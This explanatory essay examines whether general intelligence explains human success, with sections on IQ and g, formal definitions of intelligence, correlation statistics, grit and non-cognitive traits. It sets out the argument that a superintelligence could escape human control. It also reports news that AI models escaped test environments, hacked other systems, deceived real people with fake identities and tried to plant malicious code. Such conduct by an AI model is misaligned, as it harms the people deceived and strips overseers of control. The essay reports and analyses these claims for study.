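# Does General Intelligence Explain Human Success? The Debate and What It Means for Arguments About AI Risk

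## Three meanings of general intelligence

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and act well in many domains that evolution did not prepare a creature for. Humans have far more of it than any other animal, and many researchers think this explains why humans dominate other species and can decide, for example, whether gorillas keep their forests. People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often start from that claim and argue that machines with more general intelligence than humans could take charge instead. Critics answer that people also get what they want through other means, including persistence, creativity, ambition, knowledge inherited from earlier generations, and the authority and money that other people grant them.

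An imaginary mathematician has higher test scores than anyone she knows, but she works alone, holds no post and has almost no influence on the world. An imaginary government minister has ordinary scores but decides how billions are spent. The minister seems to contradict the claim that intelligence brings power. A defender of the claim might give any of three replies, each using a different meaning of "intelligence". The first is that both people are highly intelligent, since a chimpanzee would fail at either job. The second is that one odd pair proves little about how test scores and influence are related in general. The third is that the minister is, in the sense that matters, the more intelligent of the two.

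### Test scores, breadth of learning and getting results

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Charles Spearman (1904) compared schoolchildren's examination marks, how bright other people thought they were, and how well they could tell apart nearly identical tones, weights and shades. Children who did well on one of these tended to do well on the others, and Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". Psychologists now summarise this pattern with a statistic called the general factor, or g, and treat an IQ score, the total from a set of mental tests, as an estimate of it. They disagree about why the pattern exists.

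g describes differences between people. If every pupil in Spearman's school had gained ten marks in every subject overnight, every correlation would have stayed exactly as it was, and so would g. A statistic that takes no notice of what everyone shares cannot by itself show what humans have and chimpanzees lack. For a similar reason it makes little sense to picture a very advanced AI as a person with an IQ of 900. IQ scales put the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15, so a score of 900 would lie 53 standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to compare anyone with.

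The AI debate mostly concerns the gap between species. A bee has an inborn ability to build hives and a beaver an instinct for dams, while a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb inside it. This example comes from *General intelligence*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. *General intelligence* argues that some set of factors, present in human brains but not in chimpanzee brains, lets people learn a huge variety of skills without an instinct for each. It leaves open how many factors there are. It also distinguishes this ability from g, arguing that someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, and would learn little from a "Fly-Q" that ranked pigeons by speed and turning radius. It does count g as modest evidence for general intelligence, because without a general ability there would probably be no IQ either.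 However, if all people shared the same broad ability and differed only in narrow talents, tests would show no g, but humans would still outlearn every ape.

General intelligence in this sense need not reach the human level, since a mind might learn many domains but be weaker than a person in each. It also has limits. Humans can work out how to send probes to other planets, but nobody can recover a long random string from its secure cryptographic hash, a fixed-length code computed from the string.

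In a broader sense, general intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, called goal-achieving ability here. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found that most definitions of intelligence converge on this ability. *What is Intelligence?*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, bases its working definition on their work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and president, similarly define intelligence as predicting events and steering them towards a preferred outcome in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask readers not to think of "artificial book smarts".

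By this standard the minister may well be ahead. The mathematician has great problem-solving ability, the skill at reasoning, learning and finding solutions that intelligence tests and AI benchmarks roughly measure. That ability is only one means of getting results. But the comparison depends on what each of them wants. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that steering has no single correct destination, so an observer can judge how well a person steers only after learning where the person meant to go. If the mathematician wants only to prove theorems, she may be doing better than the minister. MIRI adds that if two agents achieve the same thing, the one who uses fewer resources should be called more intelligent. This would count against the minister, who uses more resources than most people.

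A sentence about "more intelligence" can therefore mean three different things. In August 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, said that people would see AI systems gain "more and more ability to escape control" as they get smarter. Egan (2026) reported the remark for CNN in *Godfather of AI*, a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

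If "smarter" means something like g, Hinton is claiming that systems with higher scores across a set of mental tests also escape more often. Researchers could check this by ranking systems on both measures. It might turn out false, because a system could get the top score on every test and never try to escape.

If general intelligence means breadth of learning, the remark implies that a more general system has more ways to get out, since getting out may call for skill with networks, software and people, and such a system can learn all three. Egan also reported a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that an Anthropic model, unprompted, had used fake identities to deceive real people and had tried to plant malicious code, which takes more than one kind of skill.

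If "intelligence" is replaced with "the ability to achieve goals", the sentence is close to true by definition, because a system that is better at getting what it wants is better at getting out if it wants to. Likewise, the claim that intelligence explains human success becomes the claim that people succeed because they are good at succeeding. The phrase "wide range of environments" still adds some content, since it implies that whoever achieves their goals in one setting will tend to achieve them in others. Evidence could support or undermine that claim.

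### What counts as success

The word "success" is as ambiguous as "intelligence." Different writers use it to mean years of schooling and good marks, income and wealth, office and its authority, or discoveries and inventions. In arguments about AI, it often means a species' control of its surroundings.

There is no reason to expect one answer for all of these. Schools sort pupils by exams that resemble intelligence tests, so test scores should matter a good deal there. Income also depends on what an occupation pays and what parents leave to their children, and holding office requires the consent, or at least the obedience, of others. A discovery may come after many failed attempts, and only one attempt has to succeed. Human control over the planet is not a property of any individual. Comparing people with one another cannot settle why humans build cities and chimpanzees do not, nor does the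 gap between the species settle why one human outranks another.

Spearman saw part of the problem. Critics of public examinations in his day objected that a man who was good at Greek syntax might be bad at leading troops or running a province. Spearman proposed to measure how much general intelligence, in his sense of g, counted towards each post, and to weigh it against other qualities the post required, such as force of will, honesty and zeal. Later researchers have pursued the same programme with far larger samples.

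### Reading a correlation

Most of the evidence about people comes as correlations, and Spearman's marks for French and English show how to read one. The pupils were boys at a small preparatory school, and his chief figures for it rested on 22 of them. "English" covered all the lessons that the school taught in that language, history, geography and scripture included. For each boy, let x be his distance above or below the middle of the group in French, and y his distance above or below it in English. The correlation is

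r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

where Σ means "add up over all the boys". If boys who are strong in French tend also to be strong in English, most of the products xy are positive and r moves towards 1. With no tendency either way r is near 0, and if strength in one goes with weakness in the other it falls towards −1. For French and English Spearman found 0.67.

The correlation between French and English marks is 0.67, so if a boy scores one standard deviation above the average in French, the best guess for his English mark is 0.67 of a standard deviation above the average. The variance explained is the share of the variance in English marks (their average squared distance from the mean) that such guesses account for. It equals the square of the correlation, here 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45%. The remaining 55% is the variation in English marks among boys with the same French mark.

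LessWrong's contributors cite the same correlation and conclude that the English score could predict 67% of the variation in French. They make the common mistake of treating the correlation as the share of variance explained, which is the correlation squared. When Spearman found a correlation of 0.86 between what the Latin marks had in common and what the French marks had in common, he squared it and reported an overlap of 74%. The error is proportionally larger for weak correlations. A correlation of 0.3 explains 9% of the variance, less than a third of the 30% that someone making this mistake would report.

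"Explained" is a statistical term here and does not imply causation. In Spearman's example, the fortunes of two men who hold shares in the same stock rise and fall together, though neither man's wealth affects the other's.

A correlation also allows many exceptions. If marks follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.67 means that roughly one in four of the boys in the upper half for French will be in the lower half for English. Music correlated at between 0.51 and 0.63 with the four school subjects, yet Spearman noted that the school's best musician was far from standing high intellectually. A society could contain both the mathematician and the minister whether test scores and influence were closely correlated or unrelated, so single cases are weak evidence of how the two are related.

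A correlation also depends on the group studied. Suppose another school admitted only boys who were good at French, so that their French marks spread half as widely, but each French mark still went with the same expected English mark and the same scatter around it. The correlation would drop from 0.67 to about 0.41, and the variance explained from 45% to 17%, although the link between the subjects had not changed. Statisticians call it range restriction when a correlation weakens because the people studied are similar on the predictor. It matters for any study of scientists, managers or students at selective universities, because they have usually been selected for ability.

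Spearman met an early version of this problem. Researchers at Columbia University had compared students' college marks with laboratory tests and found an average correlation of only 0.06. Spearman replied that university students are "more or less a selection of the most able" and so resemble one another more than schoolchildren do. But he mainly blamed careless testing, since the Columbia staff had examined students three at a time and given each one 22 tests in 45 minutes, while also recording the shape of the student's nose and ears. A low correlation can therefore come from careless measurement as well as from a narrow range of ability.

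### The argument for AI risk

Versions of the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous differ in emphasis, but the usual form has four steps.

1. Humans dominate other species because of their general intelligence.
2. AI systems can come to exceed humans in general intelligence, and in time by a wide margin. A system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work is a superintelligence.
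3. Less intelligent beings cannot reliably control much more intelligent ones, so humans could not count on controlling a superintelligence.
4. If its goals conflicted with human interests, humanity could lose control of its own future or die out.

Hinton gave the first step of the argument in November 2026 on the American television programme *Firing Line*. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), he attributed human dominance to intelligence rather than physical strength, and expected people to lose control once AI became many times more intelligent than them. Yudkowsky and Soares also start from human dominance. The first chapter of their book is titled "Humanity's Special Power", according to its online *Resources for Chapter 1*. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* illustrates the third step with the mountain gorilla, whose survival now depends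 on human goodwill.

Claiming that AI will exceed human intelligence requires comparing very different minds. Yudkowsky and Soares address this problem in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*. They grant that if one sister composes better music and the other writes better novels, it may be impossible to say which is smarter. But if one sister is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, they think it silly to insist that the two are equally smart.

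Hinton has asked people to name a case in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. When Lazarus interviewed him for *The Spectator*, the only example Hinton could offer was a baby controlling its mother, and he added that the mother is wired to respond.

The last step adds a claim about goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that as minds get better at prediction, their predictions will converge, because there is only one reality to predict. They argue that getting better at steering toward outcomes doesn't make minds share goals in the same way, since two equally able generals can fight on opposite sides. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

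## General intelligence as the foundation of human power

One objection to the claim that humans dominate because of general intelligence is that a professor with an IQ of 160 can be starving while a chief executive with an IQ of 120 is a billionaire. Yudkowsky (2006) responded to this objection in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which became a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He agreed that much besides "book smarts" helps people get ahead, including enthusiasm, social skills, education, musical talent and rationality, but replied that all of these are cognitive. Social skills, for example, "reside in the brain, not the liver". He added that no chief executives or professors are chimpanzees.

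Yudkowsky made the remark about the liver to correct a common picture of advanced AI, in which a machine is brilliant at chess and mathematics but hopeless at persuading anyone. If persuasion and long-term strategy are also work that brains do, a machine that does brain work better than people could excel at them too. But this does not show that these skills come from one ability, and charm and mathematics might have little in common beyond their dependence on the brain. A beaver's instinct for building dams is also in its brain, and that instinct is very narrow.

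Comparing humans with chimpanzees supports the argument better than comparing professors with chief executives. Every professor and chief executive has a kind of intelligence that no chimpanzee has, and both careers seem to require it. But a requirement that everyone meets cannot determine who does best, so Yudkowsky thinks the comparison between professors and chief executives is beside the point. He likens the differences between people that g summarises to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants".

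Chimpanzees lack schools, written records and banks as well as human-level intelligence, so comparing them with humans does not show which difference explains human power. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) attributes that power mainly to knowledge that people share and accumulate over time.

Yudkowsky extends his reasoning to weapons and money, arguing that both are products of intelligence and that people are therefore wrong to say intelligence is no match for them. Early humans had no remarkable claws, teeth or armour, and nothing about them suggested that their descendants would drive tanks. This is a good account of where guns came from but a weaker one of who has power today, because a guard can carry a rifle that others invented without knowing how to make one.

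### One advantage behind many skills

Contributors to LessWrong compare humans with other primates by imagining an ancient Greek who watches a ship's captain, a smith, a spearman and a swordsman. The four occupations look unrelated, and learning to fight with a spear does not teach anyone to fight with a sword and shield. Yet humans are better than other primates at all four. Evolution did not prepare humans for ironwork, let alone for building space probes or proving theorems, so a separate inborn talent for each is implausible. It would be a strange coincidence for one species to lead in all of these tasks if they had no mental work in common.

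The tasks probably share some underlying work. LessWrong's contributors offer a deliberately oversimplified sketch of what it might be. All four occupations seem to involve breaking a plan into chunks and ordering them in time, which the cerebral cortex may do, and correcting movements as they happen, which the cerebellum may do. A species with better versions of both would improve at all four occupations at once. The general hypothesis is looser. It allows for any number of new mental algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources, as long as the same package helps with a very wide range of tasks.

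If that is right, comparing people with each other is the wrong way to find the package, as the "Fly-Q" for pigeons was meant to show. In the essay *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to studies of what IQ is worth in the labour market. He points out that these studies compare people only with other people, and asks how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

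The pigeon analogy has limits, because pigeons differ in wing area and weight, and an engineer who related these differences to lift would learn something about flight. Differences between people could likewise help explain what separates people from apes, if the same brain mechanisms cause both.

Humans' success at many different tasks can also lead people to overestimate how much mental work those tasks share. Some researchers predicted that only a general AI could play superhuman Go, but AlphaGo did it without being able to learn any other domain. LessWrong's contributors therefore treat the overlap between tasks as a matter of degree. Driving a red car takes nearly the same mental work as driving a blue one, so a system that can do one can almost do the other. Playing noughts and crosses has almost nothing in common with recognising cats in photographs. The contributors suspect that people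 usually underestimate the overlap because they easily see the difference between a ship and an anvil but not the abilities that all humans share. They add that analysing the psychology of people who disagree cannot establish facts about the world.

### Measuring the ability to achieve goals

An argument that compares people, apes and machines needs a scale that fits all of them, and IQ tests fit only people. Legg and Hutter turned goal-achieving ability into a formula:

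Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action based on everything seen and done so far. An environment, μ, is anything a computer program could simulate that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Υ is the agent's "universal intelligence".

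The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. An environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that collects the full reward in the simple environment and half the reward in the complicated one earns 0.125 from the first and about 0.0005 from the second. The agent's score is the sum of these contributions over every possible environment, so an agent that does very well at one game but badly elsewhere scores poorly.

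Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. The formula also leaves out the resources the agent uses to get its rewards, and those rewards come from the environment, even though people and machines may have different goals.

Yudkowsky wanted to compare minds that have different goals. Asking each one how satisfied it is would not work, because units of satisfaction are arbitrary, and multiplying them all by five leaves a mind's preferences exactly as they were. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he proposed counting outcomes instead. An observer lists everything that could have happened, ranks the list by what the agent wants, and counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent got. The smaller that share of the list, the more "optimization power" the agent has shown:

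bits = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses the example of an agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes, as when a family ranks eight flats and moves into its second choice. Two of the eight are at least as good as the flat it got, counting that flat itself. Since 8 ÷ 2 is 4, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, the family has achieved 2 bits of optimisation. Its first choice would have been worth 3. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so 20 bits corresponds to a share of about one in a million.

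The figure depends on which flats are on the list. If the family adds eight flats it would hate and again moves into its second choice, its new home is among the top 2 of 16, which is 3 bits, although the family has done no better than before.

A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* raised another awkward case, in which one program must output ten million identical binary digits and another must output ten million digits that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings meet the first requirement, all zeros and all ones, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings make a pleasant song, so the song earns fewer bits, even though composing it seems harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a person sees at once that a very short program solves it. Someone who submitted random strings and was told only "right" or "wrong" would find the first task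 harder. He accepted that how impressive humans find a result is more complicated than the number of bits.

The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguished this quantity from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. If intelligence were measured in bits alone, a minister who can redirect billions with a signature would look extremely intelligent. Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", and he includes the two adjectives to deal with such cases.

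"Cross-domain" means that skill in a single field is not enough. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it was better than he was at achieving its goal in a chess game. But Kasparov would have won in almost any other domain that matters, so the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, counts him as the more intelligent of the two.

"Efficient" means dividing the bits by the resources used, which lowers the minister's score. Yudkowsky soon admitted that the division was "handwaving". If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, dividing gives them equal scores. But an 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller than a 40-bit one, so the second mind is probably much better designed. He still wanted to count resources because natural selection has had 3.85 billion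 years to produce its designs and would otherwise look as intelligent as human engineers. He conceded that this might only provide a way to rank minds with the same resources, not a single number for intelligence.

Hanson preferred a production function, economists' formula for how output changes as each input changes. It could separate the effect of a person's IQ from the effect of the money or tools the person has, which is close to the issue in the dispute about professors and chief executives. Yudkowsky objected that economists take the value of inputs and outputs from market prices, which are only as sensible as the investors who set them. Another reader, on the blog Overcoming Bias, thought the definition should not include efficiency. If a supercomputer thinks at the level of a third-grader and a phone thinks at the level of a second-grader with a thousandth of the resources, people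 will still call the supercomputer more intelligent.

### How far apart people are

Defenders of the single concept also claim that all humans are close together on the scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that the range from the "village idiot" to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human.

His reason comes from evolutionary biology. Suppose an organ needs ten genes, each present in half the population. Only about one individual in 1,024 would have all ten, so the organ would hardly ever work, and natural selection could not build it. Complex organs therefore depend on genes that practically everyone has. Robins may differ in how smooth their feathers are, for example, but they all have wings. If general intelligence is a complex adaptation, Einstein and the village idiot have the same mental machinery with small variations.

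That argument concerns how brains are built, and minds of nearly the same design can still perform very differently. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that people sometimes go further and conclude that getting AI from the level of the village idiot to that of Einstein will take little effort. Chess allows a rough check of how large the differences in performance are.

Elo ratings predict the results of chess games. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500 and a professional at 2200. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the human record, so human ratings span about 2,000 points. The best chess program was rated 3558 in July 2020, less than 700 points above Carlsen's peak, although programs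 and people earn their ratings against different opponents. About three quarters of the distance between a beginner and that program lies within the human range.

A defender of the narrow range could reply that chess ability may extend far beyond any level yet seen, since Grace knows of no upper limit to performance, and programs were still improving at least 14 years after they passed the best humans. The defender could also reply that the scale may extend far below human beginners, who already know the rules, which no chimpanzee has learned. It is uncertain how far below a rating of 800 a player who made random legal moves would fall. Practice also accounts for much of the gap between a beginner and a champion, so a large difference in rating does not imply a large difference in brains. The chess figures are therefore weak evidence against the claim about design.

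Grace's evidence counts against the forecast that AI would cross the human range almost at once. Scott Alexander, reviewing it on his blog Slate Star Codex, found that in many fields computers had taken decades to get from mediocre human performance to the level of a genius. Grace explains the width of the human range by mutational load, the harmful mutations that everyone carries in differing numbers. Similarly, two cars of the same model perform very differently if one has a flat tyre, but that difference reveals little about how hard it would be to design a faster car. In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein, but he did not withdraw his view that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's.

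### The price of a broad definition

The reply about the professor and the chief executive uses "intelligence" in two senses. At first the word means what IQ tests measure, and the professor has more of it. Later it also covers social skill and enthusiasm, because they are products of the brain. In that sense the chief executive may be more intelligent, so the pair is no longer a counterexample. But the broader sense would rule out any counterexample. If a less gifted person succeeded through stubbornness, the stubbornness would count as intelligence, because it is also a product of the brain.

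Wealth can also be counted as intelligence. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* called it a way of outsourcing intelligence, because the buyer of a phone benefits from the work of the engineers who designed it. If all of this counts, "intelligence brings success" is again true by definition, and Stalin might qualify as the most intelligent person of his time.

The ability to find a solution can be hard to separate from the means to carry it out. On Overcoming Bias, a reader asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if there were no human to move the pieces for it. Someone else asked how anyone could then tell Deep Blue from a heavy metal box. Both have a point. Observers learn about a mind from its effects, but most people would say that a chess computer with nobody to move its pieces can still find the best move and only lacks the means to play it.

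The comparison with chimpanzees relies on breadth of learning, not on the broad definition of intelligence, and it could have been shown to be false, for example if apes had learned unfamiliar skills as readily as children do. To make a similarly testable claim about people, a defender would have to define intelligence beforehand, perhaps as how fast someone learns unfamiliar tasks, and then check whether people who have more of it get more of what they want. The study would measure enthusiasm, money and rank separately, and any of them might turn out to matter more than intelligence.

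## Persistence, creativity and ambition as separate ingredients

The idea that success takes several qualities together is older than the intelligence test. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton attributed eminence, by which he meant a lasting reputation rather than high office, to a combination of ability, zeal and the capacity for hard labour. He called this combination a "triple event", as if three chance events had to coincide. If one person in ten had each quality, and the qualities were unrelated, only one person in a thousand would have all three.

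Galton believed that people inherit all three, and that a person born with them would "fret and strive until the hindrance is overcome". He thought no circumstances could have kept the statesman Lord Brougham in obscurity. His argument is partly circular, because he described a nature that keeps climbing until it reaches the top and then said it was almost a contradiction in terms to doubt that such people would become eminent. He also pointed to the many men who had risen from humble beginnings before middle age, but he could not count the people with the same nature who had failed to rise. Later researchers addressed this problem by measuring people's traits first and then waiting to see what became of them.

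### When the ingredients multiply

Galton gave no rule for combining his three qualities. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed one for talent, in which the components multiply. *Talent Development as a Multidimensional, Multiplicative, and Dynamic Process* sets out this model, which concerns the inherited components of talent in a particular field. The same rule can describe broader traits:

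achievement = ability × persistence × creativity × ambition

Here 1 stands for the average person's level of each trait. Someone at 1.3 on all four gets 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or 2.86 times the average achievement. Someone with an ability of 2.0 who is average in everything else gets only 2.0. If the traits added up instead, the two people would score almost the same, 5.2 and 5.0, against 4 for the average person. When traits multiply, a person with twice the average ability, half the average persistence and average levels of the other traits achieves no more than the average person, and someone with zero on any trait achieves nothing.

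To see how the rule affects a whole population, suppose each trait is equally likely to be low (0.5) or high (1.5), independently of the others. Sixteen people then cover every possible combination.

| Traits on which the person is high | Number of people | Score if traits multiply | Score if traits add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.06 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.69 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.19 | 3 |
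| 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 2 |

If the traits multiply, eleven of the sixteen people fall below the average of 1, and the one person who is high on everything accounts for 32% of all achievement. If the traits add, that person accounts for 9%. Fame and scientific discovery are lopsided in roughly the way they would be if the traits multiplied. This is some evidence for multiplication, though luck and the tendency of early success to attract more would also produce a lopsided result.

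Under this rule, researchers can underestimate how much a trait matters. Among these sixteen people, each trait correlates at 0.42 with achievement, so each explains about 17% of the variance. The four separate contributions add up to 69%, and the other 31% depends on which traits occur together in the same person. A researcher who measured only ability would find that it explains about 17% and might call it a minor factor, even though moving anyone from low to high ability would triple that person's achievement.

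The model's weak point is its numbers, because multiplying scores requires a scale with a true zero. Nobody knows what zero persistence would be, or what it would mean to have twice the average amount. Adding 1 to every score would be just as reasonable, but it would shrink the all-rounder's lead over the specialist from 43% to 17%. The model is more useful for showing how several essential traits could each look unimportant than for calculating what anyone will achieve.

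### Persistence and the research on grit

Persistence means continuing to try after failing. Most research on it concerns grit, which the psychologist Angela Duckworth defined as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. People rate themselves from 1 to 5 on statements such as "Setbacks don't discourage me", and their grit score is the average of these ratings.

Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success*, studied 11,258 cadets who entered the US Military Academy at West Point in nine classes over a decade. They compared each cadet's grit score, entrance exam results (the measure of cognitive ability) and fitness test results with whether the cadet completed the six-week initiation known as Beast Barracks, what grades they earned, and whether they graduated.

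Different traits predicted different outcomes, which fits the idea that the ingredients of success depend on what counts as success, even within one institution. Entrance exams best predicted academic and military grades. Grit mattered most in Beast Barracks, where, as Duckworth put it in Penn Almanac's *Predicting Success*, "the grittier you are, the less likely you are to drop out". Grit and physical ability each predicted graduation in four years better than cognitive ability did.

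Cadets with higher exam scores also tended to have slightly less grit and to be less fit. Admission rules can produce this pattern even when the traits are unrelated among applicants, so it does not show that clever people in general give up more easily. For example, if half of applicants are high on each of two unrelated traits and an academy rejects only those low on both, a third of those admitted will be high on both traits, a third only on the first and a third only on the second. Among those admitted, the traits will correlate at −0.5 because of the admission rule. West Point's rule is less crude and the correlations there are much smaller, but selection works in the same direction. West Point also selects on exam results, so range restriction makes cognitive ability look less important for graduation than it would among all applicants.

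A later study, *Mindset about Talent Moderates the Effect of Grit on Academic Performance* (Wetzler, Farina and colleagues, 2024), analysed the records of 1,140 West Point cadets from a single class. Among cadets with the same grit and fitness, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the entrance exam had first-semester grades 0.63 of a standard deviation higher on average. The corresponding figure for grit was 0.11. Exam scores, grit and fitness together explained about 42% of the variance in grades. The published table lists 0.648 as the variance explained, but the accompanying test statistic fits only if 0.648 is the correlation, whose square is 0.42. By graduation, the corresponding figures were 0.61 for the exam and 0.09 for grit.

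Wetzler and colleagues also asked the cadets whether people can change how much talent they have. Each extra point of grit went with an extra 0.23 of a grade point among those who leaned towards thinking talent is fixed, but only 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, among those who thought it could grow. So the value of one trait can depend on another, as the multiplying rule assumes, although that rule would not have predicted this particular pattern.

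The most damaging criticism of grit came from the psychologist Marcus Credé and his colleagues Michael Tynan and Peter Harms. In *Much ado about grit* (2016) they pooled 584 results from 88 samples covering 66,807 people. Grit correlated only moderately with performance and very strongly with conscientiousness, a personality trait psychologists had studied for decades, which covers being hard-working, orderly and self-controlled. Credé told Iowa State University (2016) that many questions on the grit and conscientiousness scales are "almost word-for-word the same". The pooled correlation between grit and academic performance was 0.18, according to *Does grit protect against the adverse effects of depression on academic achievement?*, so grit explained about 3% of the variance.

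Duckworth had anticipated the overlap. According to Nautilus' *The Weak Case for Grit*, she and her colleagues argued in their first paper on grit, in 2007, that it differs from conscientiousness in its emphasis on long-term stamina. The pooled data partly support her. Perseverance predicted academic performance even among people who were equally conscientious, while sticking to the same interests predicted much less. The evidence therefore favours persistence alone over grit, which combines the two.

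Credé also found an error in the widely repeated claim that West Point cadets with above-average grit were 99% more likely to finish initial training than cadets with average grit. He put the true figure nearer 3%. The two figures are consistent if the 99% refers to odds. If 95 of every 100 average cadets finish, their odds of finishing are 19 to 1. Raising those odds by 99% makes them about 38 to 1, so about 97 in 100 finish, an increase of under 3%. Duckworth's defenders can fairly answer that the same change cuts the number who drop out almost in half, so grit can still matter a good deal for who fails even though it barely raises an already high success rate.

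Duckworth had said in public that grit "beats the pants off" IQ in some situations. In *Much Ado About Grit?*, an interview with Aldeman for Education Next, Credé also cited a 2014 paper of hers on 677 soldiers in a selection course for US Army special operations. Physical fitness explained five times as much of the variance in who got through as grit did, and IQ explained three times as much. *Predicting ranger attrition* reports that fitness was also the best predictor in a course for Army Rangers, even though the Army had already selected candidates on it, but that personality scores explained more than cognitive scores. The ranking of traits seems to vary even between courses that look similar.

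Newer reviews have found an effect of about the same size as Credé did and added some conditions. Wetzler and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Lam and Zhou, who found that grit was a modest but consistent predictor of academic achievement across cultures. *Why grit requires perseverance and passion* pooled 127 studies with 45,485 people and found that grit predicted performance better when people cared more about the activity. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* found that, in a broad sample of the German population, grit's links with income and job prestige were about a third as strong as those of cognitive ability, but its links with job satisfaction and working overtime were stronger.

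All of these studies rely on people describing themselves, and few people will admit to giving up easily. Poor measurement weakens correlations, so persistence probably has a larger effect than the questionnaires indicate, though it is not possible to tell from them how much larger.

### Ratings by a psychologist

Sweden has better data because for decades almost every young man there spent two days on tests for military service, including an intelligence test and an interview with a psychologist. The psychologist judged whether he could cope with the demands of service, including armed combat, and gave high ratings to men who showed persistence, social skills and emotional stability, which economists call non-cognitive traits.

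Lindqvist and Vestman (2011), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, linked these records to the 2006 wages of 14,703 men, who were then in their thirties or just past forty. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the intelligence test was associated with 8.9% higher wages, and being rated one standard deviation higher in the interview with 6.9% higher wages. By this measure of success, the two kinds of trait matter about equally.

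At the tenth percentile of earnings, non-cognitive ability had two and a half to four times the effect of test scores. Men with low interview ratings were more likely to lose their jobs than men with low test scores. Unemployed men with high ratings found work sooner, while test scores made no clear difference to how long men were out of work. Test scores mattered more for higher earners. Each step in the interview rating raised wages by about the same percentage at every level, but extra test points did little for low scorers and much more for high scorers. Unskilled workers and managers gained more from non-cognitive ability, and skilled workers who managed nobody gained more from cognitive ability. Lindqvist and Vestman concluded that a certain level of non-cognitive ability is needed to avoid failure, while cognitive ability is at least as important for doing well.

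The figures don't settle whether the two effects multiply or add. A man one standard deviation above average on both measures would earn 16.4% more if they multiply and 15.8% more if they add. The Swedish men also differ from the people in most stories about outstanding success. Lindqvist and Vestman left out the self-employed, so the sample contains few company founders, and it contains no women.

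How much each trait matters also changes with the economy. In *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill*, Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues (2022) used the psychologists' ratings as a measure of teamwork and leadership, and found that the wage gain from these skills roughly doubled between 1992 and 2013. The gain from cognitive skill stayed fairly stable and fell a little in the 2000s. The increase for teamwork and leadership came mostly at the top of the wage distribution and from people moving into better-paid occupations. An earlier version of the paper, *The Rising Return to Non-Cognitive Skill* (2017), suggests that the gain rose because modern work needs more people who can coordinate others. Any fixed estimate of how much intelligence contributes to success, relative to other traits, will therefore go out of date.

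### Creativity and the intelligence threshold

Creativity means producing new and useful ideas, including whole new ways of approaching a problem. Charles Darwin, Galton's cousin, doubted that cleverness was enough for it. In an 1871 letter quoted in Slater's *Galton's Heritage* (1960), he observed that many men much cleverer than discoverers "never originate anything". He guessed that discovery came from a habit of searching for the causes and meaning of things.

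The investor and essayist Paul Graham makes a similar argument in *Beyond Smart* (2021). He writes that Einstein had to be very smart, but that his important new ideas set him apart, and that universities are full of smart people who don't have such ideas. Graham's missing ingredients include obsessive interest in a topic and independence of mind, along with more ordinary ones such as enough sleep, good colleagues and writing ability, since some ideas come only while writing.

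A more precise version of this claim, which psychologists call the threshold hypothesis, holds that creativity rises with intelligence only up to some level, usually put at an IQ of about 120. If it were true, a person with an IQ of 150 would be no more likely to make a discovery than one with an IQ of 125, and which of them made one would depend on persistence, interest or luck.

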